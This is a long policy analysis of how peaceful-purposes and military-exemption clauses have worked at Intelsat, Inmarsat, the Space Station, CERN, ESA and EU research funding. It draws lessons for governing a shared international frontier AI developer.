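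The negotiators could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant, so they let the partner that provides each part, or "element", of the station decide whether a proposed use of it is for peaceful purposes. The 1998 agreement, which Russia also joined, keeps this rule and lets each partner retain jurisdiction and control over the elements it registers. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the agreement.

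Suppose the US Air Force wants to test a sensor on the station. If the test takes place in the American laboratory, the American government decides, and Europe's disapproval has no legal effect. If the test would use NASA's share of the European laboratory, Europe can refuse. But under the agreement, no partner may use its right to decide to stop another from drawing on resources, such as electricity, that come from the station's common infrastructure. A government that considers the sensor test military must still let the test draw its share of electricity.

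This compromise allowed the project to go ahead but did not settle the disagreement. In *Military use of the International Space Station*, Petras finds that the partners still disagree over the phrase and that the agreement is ambiguous about how far one partner can restrict another's military use. Petras expected commercial research to make this worse, because a company could run a "commercial" experiment useful mainly to a defence industry. The rule for outsiders is stricter, since all the partners must agree before a non-partner state or its companies can use an element of the station.

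### From satellites to a shared model

Armed forces gained some room in all three systems, and the amount depended on the wording, on who interpreted it, and on what the operator could see. Three cases are too few to show which mattered most. A simpler explanation is that the United States wanted military access and was the most powerful founder each time. In Intelsat, Forethought reports, it started with 60.1% of the votes and could hold up to 40% under the 1973 agreement. But the rules also made some difference, because American power did not produce the same result everywhere. Europe kept the right to refuse military work in its own laboratory, and Inmarsat's 1995 policy still did not cover every war that a member might consider lawful.

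A pooled body that kept the weights could see much more of how its service was used than Intelsat or Inmarsat could, because every question and document would pass through its machines. It could link each request to an account and block the accounts of defence ministries and intelligence agencies. That would come fairly close to enforcing the non-military reading of "peaceful purposes", although a software company could still build a product on the model and sell it to an army.

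Most governments are likely to accept the non-aggressive reading, but it would be much harder to enforce. A request to find flaws in power-grid software looks the same whether the user wants to repair the grid or attack it. Even if the body's staff knew the purpose, they would have to judge whether a planned operation was lawful self-defence, which governments dispute in nearly every war. In practice, the staff would probably accept the requesting government's word.

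An Intelsat-style rule would avoid some of this difficulty. The body could give armed forces the same access as everyone else but refuse to train or adapt models for them, or to lend them staff. It would always know when it was doing special work, because its own employees would be doing it. The weakness is that a general model is useful to an army almost as it stands, whereas military navigation from Intelsat would have needed new equipment in orbit. The ban would exclude some of the most sensitive projects, such as training a model on weapons data, but would leave most military staff work and intelligence analysis untouched.

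Members can also prevent the body from seeing how they use its model. An intelligence service would probably ask for a sealed installation, and if it got one, the body would know little more about how the model was used than Intelsat knew about a telephone call it carried.

Handing copies of the weights to members would lead almost automatically to the Space Station rule, with each government judging whether its own uses were peaceful, because nobody else could observe them. On the station, though, each partner provided its own elements, so European governments could at least say that they had kept their laboratory civilian. A model is a joint product. A government that took "peaceful" to mean "non-military" could keep its own copy away from its army, but it would have helped pay for the copy another member's army was using, and it could not take that copy back.

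The station's exception for shared resources would also matter if members ran their copies on a common computer cluster. Under an equivalent rule, the body could not deny a member computing time because it disapproved of the member's work. A charter with both a strict peaceful-purposes clause and guaranteed computing shares could then require the body to supply computing time for work that the clause seems to forbid.

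MacAskill's proposal to split the weights, so that at least two thirds of the founders would have to reassemble them together, would make the decision collective again. Inmarsat's Assembly also needed a two-thirds vote for substantive decisions. Its members came to accept some fighting as peaceful when the Security Council approved it, and the founders of an AI project could do the same for a war that most of them supported.

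### Exemptions for the military do something else

Laws on AI also mention military use, but usually to exempt it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature the same year. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law, including human rights.

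A peaceful-purposes clause restricts the organisation itself, whereas a military exemption limits the reach of the organisation or law over member states and leaves their armed forces as free as before. Such exemptions usually exist because governments never gave the institution any power over defence. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence. The EU's highest court has found a similar limit in the Euratom treaty on nuclear energy.

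Inmarsat's members required the organisation to act for peaceful purposes, but they exempted national security systems from the duty to notify it of competing satellite systems. A related agreement, published by IMSO (2023), lets ships use their Inmarsat terminals in foreign ports and coastal waters, but it does not apply to warships. These exemptions kept Inmarsat, and the members' agreements with each other, out of naval affairs, but they did not make Inmarsat more civilian.

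Suppose a pooled body in the EU builds a tool that selects targets for one member's artillery. The AI Act's military exemption would free the tool from the Act's rules on risk management, documentation and human oversight, although the law of war would still apply. If the body also offered the tool to civilian rescue services, the Act would cover it. This would give the body a modest incentive to build a separate version for the army alone, which civilian regulators would not examine.

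A parliament that wanted a civilian laboratory could easily mistake such an exemption for protection. A charter provision that "this agreement does not affect members' national defence" would allow the body to accept any security request. If members held copies of the weights, the provision could also stop the body's inspectors from checking copies held by their militaries.

The exemption would do the most damage in a body with an exclusive mandate, such as MAGIC. If the ban on outside development did not cover national defence, any member with enough money could train its own frontier model by placing the project under its defence ministry, and the largest military powers could continue their own training runs.

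## Why has CERN been able to refuse military work?

CERN works under a stricter rule than Intelsat, Inmarsat or the Space Station partners accepted. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN's results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". The members amended other parts of the convention in 1971 but left that sentence unchanged. People who call for a "CERN for AI" mostly want to copy CERN's cost-sharing. Whether they could also copy its military rule depends on why the rule has lasted.

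### Two rules in one sentence

CERN's rule does not use the word "peaceful", so CERN avoids the dispute over what that word means. The French text, in the physicist John Ellis's translation, commits CERN to refrain "from any activity for military purposes". Both versions restrict work according to its purpose, so CERN does not break the rule if it builds a detector to study particles and an army later buys a similar one.

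Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* traces the project from a message the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in Lausanne in 1949, through a UNESCO resolution in Florence in 1950, to the convention of July 1953. The founders wanted scientists from countries that had just fought each other to work together. The convention's ban on military work and its requirement to publish results both helped with this. Governments could see from the published results that their neighbours were not using the laboratory to prepare weapons, and without military work the laboratory had little reason to keep secrets.

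The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed the Florence resolution, although the United States never became a member of CERN. The convention limits CERN's laboratories to particle accelerators and their associated equipment and buildings, which rules out nuclear reactors. This probably made American support easier, because reactors can make plutonium for bombs, and Washington guarded reactor technology closely in the early 1950s, even from allies. The Western Allies also still restricted nuclear research in West Germany, one of the founders. With accelerators, the United States could encourage European science without releasing anything secret.

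Other articles make the rule hard to get around. Members may choose which CERN programmes they pay for, but every programme must fit the list of permitted activities, so a few willing governments could not start a defence project inside the organisation. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Members must help with the exchange of scientific information but may withhold anything they consider important to their security, so CERN cannot demand their military secrets. Any amendment needs written acceptance from every member, so a single government can keep the military rule in place.

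### The antimatter dispute

In the 1980s critics accused CERN of helping weapons designers through its ordinary research. In July 1986 physicists at CERN captured slow antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons, for the first time. When antimatter meets ordinary matter, both turn into energy. *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)* (Gsponer and Hurni, 2005) traces ideas for explosive uses of antimatter to speculations by Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller in 1946.

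The critics were worried about antimatter as a trigger for hydrogen bombs, not as the whole explosive. In *Antimatter underestimated*, first published in *Nature* in 1987, Gsponer and Hurni warned that a millionth or even a billionth of a gram might be enough to set off a large thermonuclear explosion or to power lasers. A microgram of antimatter meeting a microgram of matter releases about 180 million joules, the same as 43 kilograms of TNT. That is a small explosion, but the energy comes from a speck of material, which is why they were thinking of a trigger. Existing hydrogen bombs need a fission bomb to start them, and fission bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors try to track. A trigger that needed neither would make those controls much less useful.

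Some people in the defence world were interested in antimatter research. *Antimatter Technology for Military Purposes* (Thee, 1988), a dossier from the International Peace Research Institute in Oslo, includes excerpts from a note by the American think tank RAND on uses of annihilation energy, a press article on the defence lobby's interest, and an item on US Air Force forecasts of antimatter propellant. This is fair evidence that military planners followed the research, but not that anyone commissioned work from CERN.

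CERN physicists have usually had to answer a cruder version of the charge. In the film *Angels & Demons*, villains steal a quarter of a gram of antimatter from CERN to blow up the Vatican. Johnston (2009), in *What do they think at CERN?*, reported one physicist's estimate that the laboratory would need ten times the age of the universe, or about 140 billion years, to make that much. At the same rate, a microgram would take over half a million years and a nanogram more than five centuries.

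The estimate is rough, but it rules out CERN as a supplier of antimatter for an arsenal. It is a weaker answer to Gsponer and Hurni, because a state that wanted antimatter could build a dedicated factory, and CERN's published research would give its engineers a useful start. The convention bars CERN from working for an army but also requires it to publish its results, which armies can read too. No state is known to have built an antimatter weapon, so this gap in the convention has not yet mattered much in practice.

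### How CERN chooses its partners

About 12,000 outside researchers use CERN, and many of their home institutes also do other work. Ellis, who worked at CERN for 38 years, describes how the organisation handles this in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). Ellis once visited a possible partner with a director-general, and the meeting turned much colder after the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. CERN also ended talks with an institute seeking cooperation after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles.

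CERN accepts partners that do some military research if fences on their campuses separate the military groups from their civilian colleagues. Only the civilians may work with CERN. Non-member countries also promise in their cooperation agreements to use the results only for non-military purposes. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly check whether every visiting scientist complies. Ellis's account is a personal recollection that doesn't name the institutes or countries, so outsiders cannot check it. Ellis also uses it to argue for keeping laboratories civilian. Still, the fence is a practical test, although two recent partners have made it harder to apply.

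### Russia and the institute in Dubna

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's members had to decide what to do about two agreements. One was with Russia, which was not a member but had about a thousand scientists at CERN. The other was with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, north of Moscow, which the Soviet Union and its allies set up in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN.

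Both agreements renewed automatically for five years unless CERN gave notice at least six months before they expired. Opponents of Russia therefore needed the votes of two thirds of the 23 members, or 16, to end an agreement, and without them it would renew. The Council does not publish its votes, so the counts below come from journalists' sources.

| Date | What the CERN Council did | Reported vote |
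|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Suspended Russia's observer status and barred new collaborations | Not published |
| 25 March 2022 | Suspended Dubna's observer status and barred new projects with it | Not published |
| 16 June 2022 | Announced that it intended to end the Russian agreement, but promised only to review Dubna's | Not published |
| 15 December 2023 | Ended the agreements with Belarus (from 27 June 2024) and Russia (from 30 November 2024) | 17 for ending them, 6 abstentions |
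| March 2024 | Failed to agree on ending the Dubna agreement | Short of two thirds |
| June 2024 | Kept the Dubna agreement, which then renewed until January 2030 | 13 for ending it |

The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) names Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland as the countries that abstained in December 2023. The figure of 13 comes from the Russian science outlet T-invariant, whose article appears in Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). According to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, only Hungary clearly opposed expelling Dubna, so most of the members that saved the agreement abstained.

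The rule on military work had little to do with the break with Russia. CERN's announcement of the break (CERN, 2023) cited the continuing invasion of Ukraine and did not accuse Russian physicists of doing weapons work at the laboratory. The Geneva Observer quotes diplomats who say that ministries made the real decision, over the objections of many scientists. CERN had imposed sanctions only once before, on Yugoslavia, when the UN Security Council required them.

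Military work was central to the argument about Dubna. Ukraine's delegate to the Council, Borys Grynyov, alleged that some of the institute's research had military uses. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist on CERN's ATLAS experiment who campaigned against the agreement, made the fullest case. The institute's charter allows its results to be used only for peaceful purposes. But Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, finds that the institute's research plans list Raduga, the Dubna bureau that designs Russian cruise missiles, as a participant in a shared computing project. Institute staff teach at a local university that sent about 10% of its graduates to Raduga in 2009, and they have worked with a company on a drone powered by hydrogen fuel cells. In 2014, engineers tested electronic modules both in CERN's particle beams and on test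 stands at Raduga, where a military representative supervised the tests.

Most of this comes from the institute's own documents and a book by a former mayor of Dubna, so the links are hard to dismiss. The evidence that they led to better weapons is weaker. Hryn'ova writes that the institute's cooperation made rapid improvements in Russian missiles possible, but does not trace any particular improvement to the institute's research, let alone to CERN's. The strongest evidence is that the institute helps to train the kind of engineers a missile bureau needs.

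Swissinfo reports that CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, replied in general terms that CERN and its international collaborations do only peaceful research, that Dubna is an international body like CERN, and that the relationship is now largely symbolic. Dubna has several member states, but by Hryn'ova's figures Russia pays more than 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff are Russian. The relationship is also more than symbolic, since 244 researchers and family members from the institute still had access to CERN's sites in November 2025. Ukraine sanctioned the institute in August 2025, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that no other country has done so.

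Physically separating civilian and military groups would not settle this case. Raduga already has its own site on the other side of the Volga, and the connections run through training, shared computing and joint projects.

### An agreement with Mistral

On 15 October 2026 CERN announced a statement of intent with Mistral, which also supplies AI to the French armed forces. The partners want to build a Large Physics Model, trained on billions of simulated proton collisions, that could reconstruct collisions, identify particles and flag unexpected signals. Mistral would contribute its experience in training large models. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the physics community would share the results.

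The project fits the convention, because a model that sorts particle tracks serves CERN's own experiments and the armed forces did not ask for it. It is less clear whether Mistral passes the test that CERN applied to the institutes with lasers and missiles. If CERN turns away institutes that do military research unless they keep it separate, it should ask how Mistral separates its defence work. The French atomic energy agency has a separate directorate for weapons. A company that trains models may find separation harder, since the same engineers, code and computers can serve a physics project one month and a defence contract the next.

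CERN's announcement does not mention Mistral's military customers or Article II, though CERN could reasonably defend working with the company. The policy Ellis describes concerns research institutes, and CERN may treat a company that supplies technology differently. A statement of intent also leaves time to set conditions, such as a separate team and full publication of the model and the methods behind it. Publication matters most, because otherwise Mistral could apply what it learned about finding faint patterns in sensor data to its defence work while others had no access to that knowledge.

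A contract with a defence ministry is at least as direct a link to an army as most of those that Hryn'ova found in Dubna. Many CERN members would reply that France has not invaded a neighbour, which is a good reason to treat the two differently, but that reason doesn't come from the military rule, which applies equally to every army. The agreement could soon affect more of CERN's community. Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* reports that this Dutch physics institute, a close partner of CERN, will also introduce Mistral's system.

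### Why the rule has held

The usual explanation is that particle physics has little to offer armies. This is mostly true of CERN's results, since knowing the mass of the Higgs boson does not help anyone win a battle, but armies do value people who can build sensitive detectors and process enormous amounts of data. While CERN's members debated ending the Russian agreement, one worry was that physicists who had to go home would end up in the Russian war effort, The Geneva Observer reports. Armies can recruit such people without sending CERN a request, so its rule against military work does not apply.

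A second explanation is that member states had their own weapons laboratories. This fits Britain and France, which built nuclear weapons in national facilities, but it doesn't explain why smaller members without such facilities didn't press CERN for military work. The narrow list of permitted activities probably explains more, because a government that wanted a weapon or a code-breaking machine would have found nothing at CERN designed to make one.

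CERN's ban on military work gives it grounds to refuse requests, but its duty to publish its results seems to have done the most to discourage them. A defence ministry gains little from a result that its enemies can read at the same time. Ellis makes a similar point about partners, calling the duty to publish a significant obstacle to working with institutes that do military research.

None of this shows whether the rule would hold if a member state pushed hard for military work. The known disputes concern outside partners and other people's use of CERN's results, not a member state's demand for work by CERN's staff. CERN may have kept its rule partly because no powerful government has wanted it broken.

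DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, does similar research to CERN, publishes openly and has guiding principles that commit it to peaceful, civilian goals. In June 2024 its directors nevertheless opened a discussion on whether to allow military research, which led to protests and a petition against it, Altmann and colleagues report. Germany provides most of DESY's money, and the laboratory can revise its own principles, whereas CERN would need every member's consent. DESY's X-ray source is also more useful to industry and materials research than CERN's collider, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the legal difference from that of the practical one. The institute at Dubna also has a promise of peaceful use in its charter, but one state pays for most of it. CERN's members pay according to national income and have one vote each, which makes it hard for any of them to treat the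 laboratory as its own.

### What a frontier AI developer could copy

Armies have little use for CERN's products, and this has protected CERN more than anything else. A frontier AI developer would lack that protection. A list of permitted activities like CERN's would not solve the problem, because the list would have to include training a general model, which is what armies want. A body that built only specialised scientific models, such as the one CERN and Mistral plan, would be in a much safer position, but it would not be a frontier developer in the usual sense.

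CERN can also publish its research without arming anyone, but a shared AI developer that released its model weights would give hostile states and criminals the same abilities as its members. If it withheld the weights for that reason, its members would have a technology their rivals lacked, and their armies would have a reason to ask for it.

Britain and France could turn to their own weapons laboratories for military work, but few members of a shared AI body would have a national alternative to it. Even fewer would have one if the body had an exclusive mandate.

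The legal protections would be easier to copy. Founders could write "no concern with work for military requirements" into a charter, require every member's consent to change it, forbid staff to take instructions from governments and give each state one vote. MacAskill's design, with its American majority, departs most clearly from this model. Getting governments to sign would be the hard part. CERN's founders gave up almost nothing by banning military work in 1953, because they did not expect its accelerators to produce weapons. The founders of an AI body would give up help that their defence ministries already buy elsewhere.

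## How did European space and research programmes come to accept defence work?

The European Space Agency (ESA) began with a promise much like Inmarsat's and for decades stayed out of defence projects. In November 2025 its members funded a programme meant partly for armed forces, without amending the agency's founding treaty. ESA is a closer match than CERN for a pooled AI body, because armies can use an observation satellite, like a frontier model, with little modification. EU research funding has also started to open to defence work, which matters because a European AI laboratory would probably train its models on computers that the EU helps to pay for.

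### Fifty years of one phrase

European governments signed ESA's convention in 1975. Article II gives the agency's purpose as cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes" (FCDO, 1981). A 2015 paper from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, explains that governments never meant ESA to be the base for a large European military effort in space. They wanted goals that nobody would dispute, and science suited that aim well. Members that needed spy satellites built them at home, although ESA's Ariane rockets carried military payloads into orbit.

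An early push towards defence came through ESA. In 2000, as EU governments were starting a common security and defence policy, the agency asked three "wise men" how it should respond. They were Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, the French banker Jean Peyrelevade, and Lothar Späth, who ran the German technology company Jenoptik. They concluded that the new policy would be incomplete without a space component. Slijper, who criticised the trend in 2008 for the Transnational Institute, a left-leaning research group in Amsterdam, points out that Jenoptik was a major arms and space company. In 2002 the European Parliament passed its first resolution on space to include military applications.

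ESA's convention did not change, but the agency's officials began to read it differently. Slijper traces the reading of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" to a talk that the head of ESA's Brussels office gave to visitors from the NATO Defence College in January 2007. At about the same time ESPI, a space policy institute in Vienna, observed that ESA was reinterpreting its mandate to allow dual-use work that was not aggressive. Jean-Jacques Dordain, then the agency's director general, told Flight International that there was no wall between civil and defence needs. The magazine added that ESA had never worked on a defence project. Klimburg-Witjes, a researcher at the University of Vienna, quotes a 2014 remark in which Dordain went further and said that ESA "is not a civilian agency" but an agency for peaceful purposes.

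The member states were slower to move. At the EU Space Week in Helsinki in December 2019, Dordain's successor, Johann-Dietrich Wörner, said that one could normally call defence peaceful, but that ESA's members had "a rather radical interpretation" of the phrase. He said the agency was therefore not working on any military project, the Jersey Evening Post reported.

That is hard to reconcile with what ESA says now. Early in 2026 the agency told the journalist Andrew Parsonson that it and its members had "consistently" taken Article II to prohibit only aggressive activities. Parsonson's *What does "exclusively peaceful" really mean?* also quotes Sarah Madden, a space lawyer in London, who says that ESA has read the phrase this way for at least 20 years and that members have voted for programmes with defence or security aspects. Madden is probably right about the agency's lawyers and officials,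 but Wörner was talking about the governments, who decide which programmes to fund.

### Civilian satellites with security users

By then ESA had helped build two systems that security agencies use. The EU, a separate organisation with different members, owns both, and ESA does most of the technical work on them.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is under civilian control. Besides its open signals, it has an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, which is harder to jam or fake. Only users authorised by governments can receive it. Each EU country decides which of its agencies qualify and can include its armed forces.

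Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, started with environmental monitoring and disaster relief, although its original name, Global Monitoring for Environment and Security, already included security. In 2003 the European Commission was still assessing whether the programme could serve the new defence policy. Copernicus now has a security service that supports border control, surveillance at sea and the EU's missions abroad. In 2008 Slijper asked whether ESA would know if a member used its satellite data to plan an attack. It probably would not, because ESA builds the satellites and does not follow each image to its final user.

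Engineers built both systems for civilians, and governments then decided who else could use them, so neither system required a vote on whether ESA should do defence work. A decade later, the agency's leaders could therefore easily argue that they were asking for nothing very new.

### The vote in Bremen

Josef Aschbacher, who became ESA's director general in 2021, openly asked for a defence programme. According to *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, a news report reposted by the campaign group Space4Peace, he said that members had discussed the wording of the convention at length in 2024 and agreed that it covered defence. He argued that the best proof was that national governments had asked for a programme. The European Commission wanted one as well. Its commissioner for defence and space, Andrius Kubilius, addressed the June 2025 meeting of ESA's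 Council, where members passed a resolution. ESA (2025) describes the resolution as enabling a new optional programme, European Resilience from Space (ERS).

ERS is supposed to link national and European satellites so that governments get images, positioning and secure communications quickly in a crisis. In *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*, a 2025 speech, Aschbacher promised observation satellites that could image the same place again in under 30 minutes. Countries would keep full control of their own systems and let others use spare capacity. He said that ESA would not replace national military satellites, and that "no new legal or international agreements are required".

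Ministers meeting in Bremen on 26 and 27 November adopted a resolution stating that ESA's framework provides the credentials and tools to develop space systems "for security and defence". ESA (2025) quoted the resolution at its press conference, under a heading that announced a "clear defence and security mandate". The phrase "for security and defence" is the main change of wording, and it appears in a resolution rather than in the convention, which could have been amended only if every member state accepted the change.

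The ministers also committed €22.3 billion to ESA for about three years, 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation. Payload's *ESA Keeps the Door Open for More Defense Funding* reports that ERS raised €1.2 billion, about 5% of the total, against the €1.35 billion that ESA had sought. ESA normally closes subscriptions when the ministers' meeting ends. This time it kept them open for another year because defence ministries had had too little time to move money, and it hoped to raise at least €250 million more.

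ESA (2025) called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change. It also announced a letter of intent with Poland about a possible new centre for security and dual-use applications. In January 2026 ESA appointed the head of a new directorate whose tasks include serving the security and defence priorities of ESA's member states and the EU.

Members funded the programme before its detailed requirements were settled. European Spaceflight's *ESA Proposes €1B Budget to Align European Space Capabilities for Defence* reported before the Bremen vote that the Commission would supply only broad requirements by November, with specifics to follow in 2026. De Selding's *Paperwork done, European Defence Agency ISR constellation requirements to be delivered* (2026) reported that seven months after the vote, ESA had still not received the future users' list of needs from the EU's defence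 agency, though it was due soon. On 17 September ESA (2026) announced the programme's first two contracts, for the design of the EU's planned observation service for security and defence. The Commission is paying for both contracts, which went to ICEYE, a Finnish maker of radar satellites, and Leonardo, an Italian defence company. The first demonstration satellites should fly by 2028, according to the Council of the EU's note *ESA European Resilience from Space (ERS) Programme* (2026).

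### How some members can go ahead without the rest

ESA has mandatory and optional activities. Every member must help pay for the mandatory ones, which include the science programme, roughly in proportion to its national income. Everything else, including rockets and human spaceflight, is optional, and only the members that choose to take part in a programme fund and direct it.

A majority of all the member states must accept a new optional programme as ESA work. Members that do not want to take part then have three months to say so. The rest write a declaration that sets out the programme's content and budget, and each chooses how much to pay. States that stay out cannot vote on matters that concern only that programme. Some declarations also set a minimum, which for ESA's part of the Copernicus satellites is 80% of the planned budget.

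Contributors get most of their money back as contracts for their own companies, roughly in proportion to what they paid. Slijper argues that this rule raises costs, because the best supplier does not always win. The rule also gives a government a reason to join a programme even if its defence ministry has little interest.

ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) shows that members used this freedom unevenly in the observation part of ERS. The first column below covers preparation for the EU's observation service, and the second covers smaller projects, several of them driven by one or a few countries.

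| Country | EU service, € million | Other projects, € million | Total, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 3.0 | 327.0 | 330.0 |
| Poland | 55.0 | 54.0 | 109.0 |
| Italy | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Germany | 15.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| Austria | 1.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| France | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ireland | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
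| All contributors | 166.6 | 490.9 | 657.6 |

Spain paid half of the total, and nearly all of its money went to one group of projects that had no other contributor. Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024, paid nothing, so neutral states were not the only ones to stay out.

All three long-standing neutral members joined. Switzerland provided more than half the money for one project, called ALPSTAR. Austria put most of its contribution into a network for sharing services in a crisis. Ireland contributed €1 million, a token sum next to the €170 million it pledged to ESA over five years. ESA (2025) presented that larger pledge as a way to strengthen Irish space companies. Switzerland's total pledge was CHF 781 million, the seventh largest, and EPFL (2026), a technical university in Lausanne, reported that it guaranteed Swiss institutions access to ESA's tenders.

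These payments are better evidence of the neutral states' views than ministers' speeches, but a government may pay for different reasons. It may agree that defensive work is peaceful, want contracts, or pay the minimum to get a vote on how the programme develops. For Ireland, the last two seem more likely than the first. None of the three states used its right to stay out, which weakens the idea that NATO members forced the change on them.

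An AI body could copy these rules, but they would not separate participating members from the others as clearly. Each optional space programme buys its own satellites, so a state that stays out of ERS can say it did not pay for them. A defence programme at an AI body would start from a model that every member had already paid to train, and the optional part might be only the last few per cent of the work.

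### War, Washington, budgets and industry

ESA's officials had adopted a broader reading of "peaceful" by 2007 or 2008, almost twenty years before the agency became willing to pay for defence. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and later doubts about American protection came too late to have caused the new reading. The most likely cause is the EU's new defence policy, with help from industry. Slijper describes a panel of about 150 experts that advised the Commission on space and security in 2004 and 2005, with industry taking part. He also describes a Brussels think tank with arms-industry funding that hosted meetings on the subject.

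The war may have been necessary for the defence money, but the money did not follow immediately. ESA's ministers met in November 2022, nine months after the invasion, and their resolution opens by describing "exceptional times of global opportunities and challenges" (ESA, 2022). The agency got its first dedicated defence programme only three years later. Such programmes take years to prepare, and ministers agree on budgets only about every three years, so 2025 may have been the first real chance.

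Doubts about the United States fit the timing better. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) attributes the agency's shift over the previous year to fear of Russian threats to satellites and to reliance on a less dependable United States for military space services. Aschbacher's Brussels speech mentioned "wavering US support" along with Russian drones in EU airspace and the jamming of navigation signals. A director general asking ministers for money has reason to list every threat, so the speech doesn't show which ones were persuasive.

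Rising defence budgets gave ESA its own reason to accept defence work. Aschbacher cited a forecast that European defence spending would grow from under 2% to over 3% of GDP within five years, and a German plan to spend €35 billion on space defence by 2030, which is over one and a half times ESA's new budget. If ESA had stayed out of defence, most of the growth in European space spending would have gone elsewhere. But Germany put only €17 million into the observation part of ERS, so ESA has not captured much of that growth yet.

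The pattern of payments suggests that industrial interests mattered more than fear of Russia, since Spain would hardly be the largest payer if the Russian threat had decided how much each country gave. Poland fits both explanations because it borders Russia and Ukraine and also hopes to host the new ESA centre. ISS Tracker's *How Spain and Poland pushed Europe's new priorities with record contributions* notes that Poland's €109 million for the new programme was equal to more than half of its entire 2022 pledge to ESA. The war and Washington probably explain why defence became acceptable in 2025, and the contracts that contributors get in return explain much of who paid.

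### Lawful and overdue, or a broken promise?

The law supports the change. International practice favours the broader reading of "peaceful" for satellites in orbit, and the member states are entitled to interpret their own treaty. They did so in a resolution, and each then decided separately whether to pay. Aschbacher also argues that no European country can afford such a system alone. Parsonson regrets the change but sees no obvious alternative to ESA. The French and German space agencies have national mandates, and the EU's own space agency relies on ESA for the technical side of its main programmes.

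Critics object mostly to how the change came about. If Wörner described the members' view correctly in 2019, states had an understanding that went beyond the words of the convention, and it disappeared within six years without any parliament having to ratify the change. Klimburg-Witjes argues that the vagueness of "peaceful" gives ESA so much leeway to support its members' military activities. A government that had relied on the old understanding could have vetoed an amendment, but it could do little against a new reading backed by a majority except decline to fund the work.

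Parsonson worries about priorities. Ministers pledged 66% more than ESA had asked for in the first phase of its new observation programme, while human and robotic exploration fell more than 20%, or almost €800 million, short. Exploration has little military use and, unlike science, no guaranteed income. The figures don't prove that defence took the money. The observation phase exceeded its target by only €67 million, and Germany pledged €885 million to exploration and €17 million to ERS observation. Spain and Poland did favour the new programme over exploration, so defence may have drawn money from exploration in some member states. Ministers have called an extra meeting in Italy for December 2026 to settle the exploration plans.

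Satellites and ground stations that serve armies can become targets. Parsonson cites a 2026 Hezbollah missile strike on a Luxembourg company's commercial ground station in Israel. Nobody has threatened ESA's own sites, but the agency's civilian staff did not take their jobs expecting this risk.

The claim that the change was lawful is much stronger than ESA's claim that nothing changed. The agency called the mandate historic in November 2025 and described its interpretation as consistent a few months later. Both can be true only if defence work was always permitted and the members had chosen not to do it. In that case, ESA's civilian character depended on the members' restraint, and the convention protected it only as long as they agreed.

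### Research grants and supercomputers

EU research funding had a firmer rule. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of about €95 billion, and the regulation that set it up requires its main part to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The EU pays for defence research through a separate European Defence Fund of nearly €8 billion. The civilian rule applies to a project's purpose, so a university can still get a grant for a rescue drone that an army might later buy.

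The Commission began to question this separation in a January 2024 white paper. It offered three options: improve the existing arrangement, remove the civilian rule from parts of the next programme, or create a new fund for dual-use research. Several large university associations preferred the first. Universities worry about secrecy, about losing foreign partners and staff, and about their civilian commitments. In April 2025 the Commission proposed letting the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that invests in startups, support defence products too. In July it proposed a €175 billion successor programme for 2028 to 2034 that would allow dual-use research.

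In December 2026 the civilian rule still governs most of Horizon Europe, and the programme's successor is not due to start until January 2028. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council both have to approve the successor's rules, so changing that rule needs more open consent than ESA's change did.

The effects may first reach a pooled AI laboratory through its computers. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states, co-owns or co-funds large public supercomputers such as Jupiter in Germany. The EU allocates a share of the computing time that reflects what it paid, up to half, and has offered that share for civilian research. The host country and its partners allocate the rest under national rules. A defence ministry that cannot apply for the EU's share might therefore still get national time, if the host's law and the computing centre's statutes permit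 it.

The planned AI gigafactories complicate this, because private investors are supposed to pay for much of them and sell computing time to companies. A civilian-use rule that covered only the publicly funded hours would not stop an arms manufacturer from buying the others. The EU, the host states and the investors would have to settle in their contracts whether to allow such sales.

EFAI is to get its public computing time from the participating countries. Its statutes could allow a security request that a computing centre's rules forbid, or the reverse. If it used machines in several countries, the same request might be allowed in one but not another, and governments would have an incentive to send it where the rules were loosest.

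## What happened when states tried to share nuclear technology?

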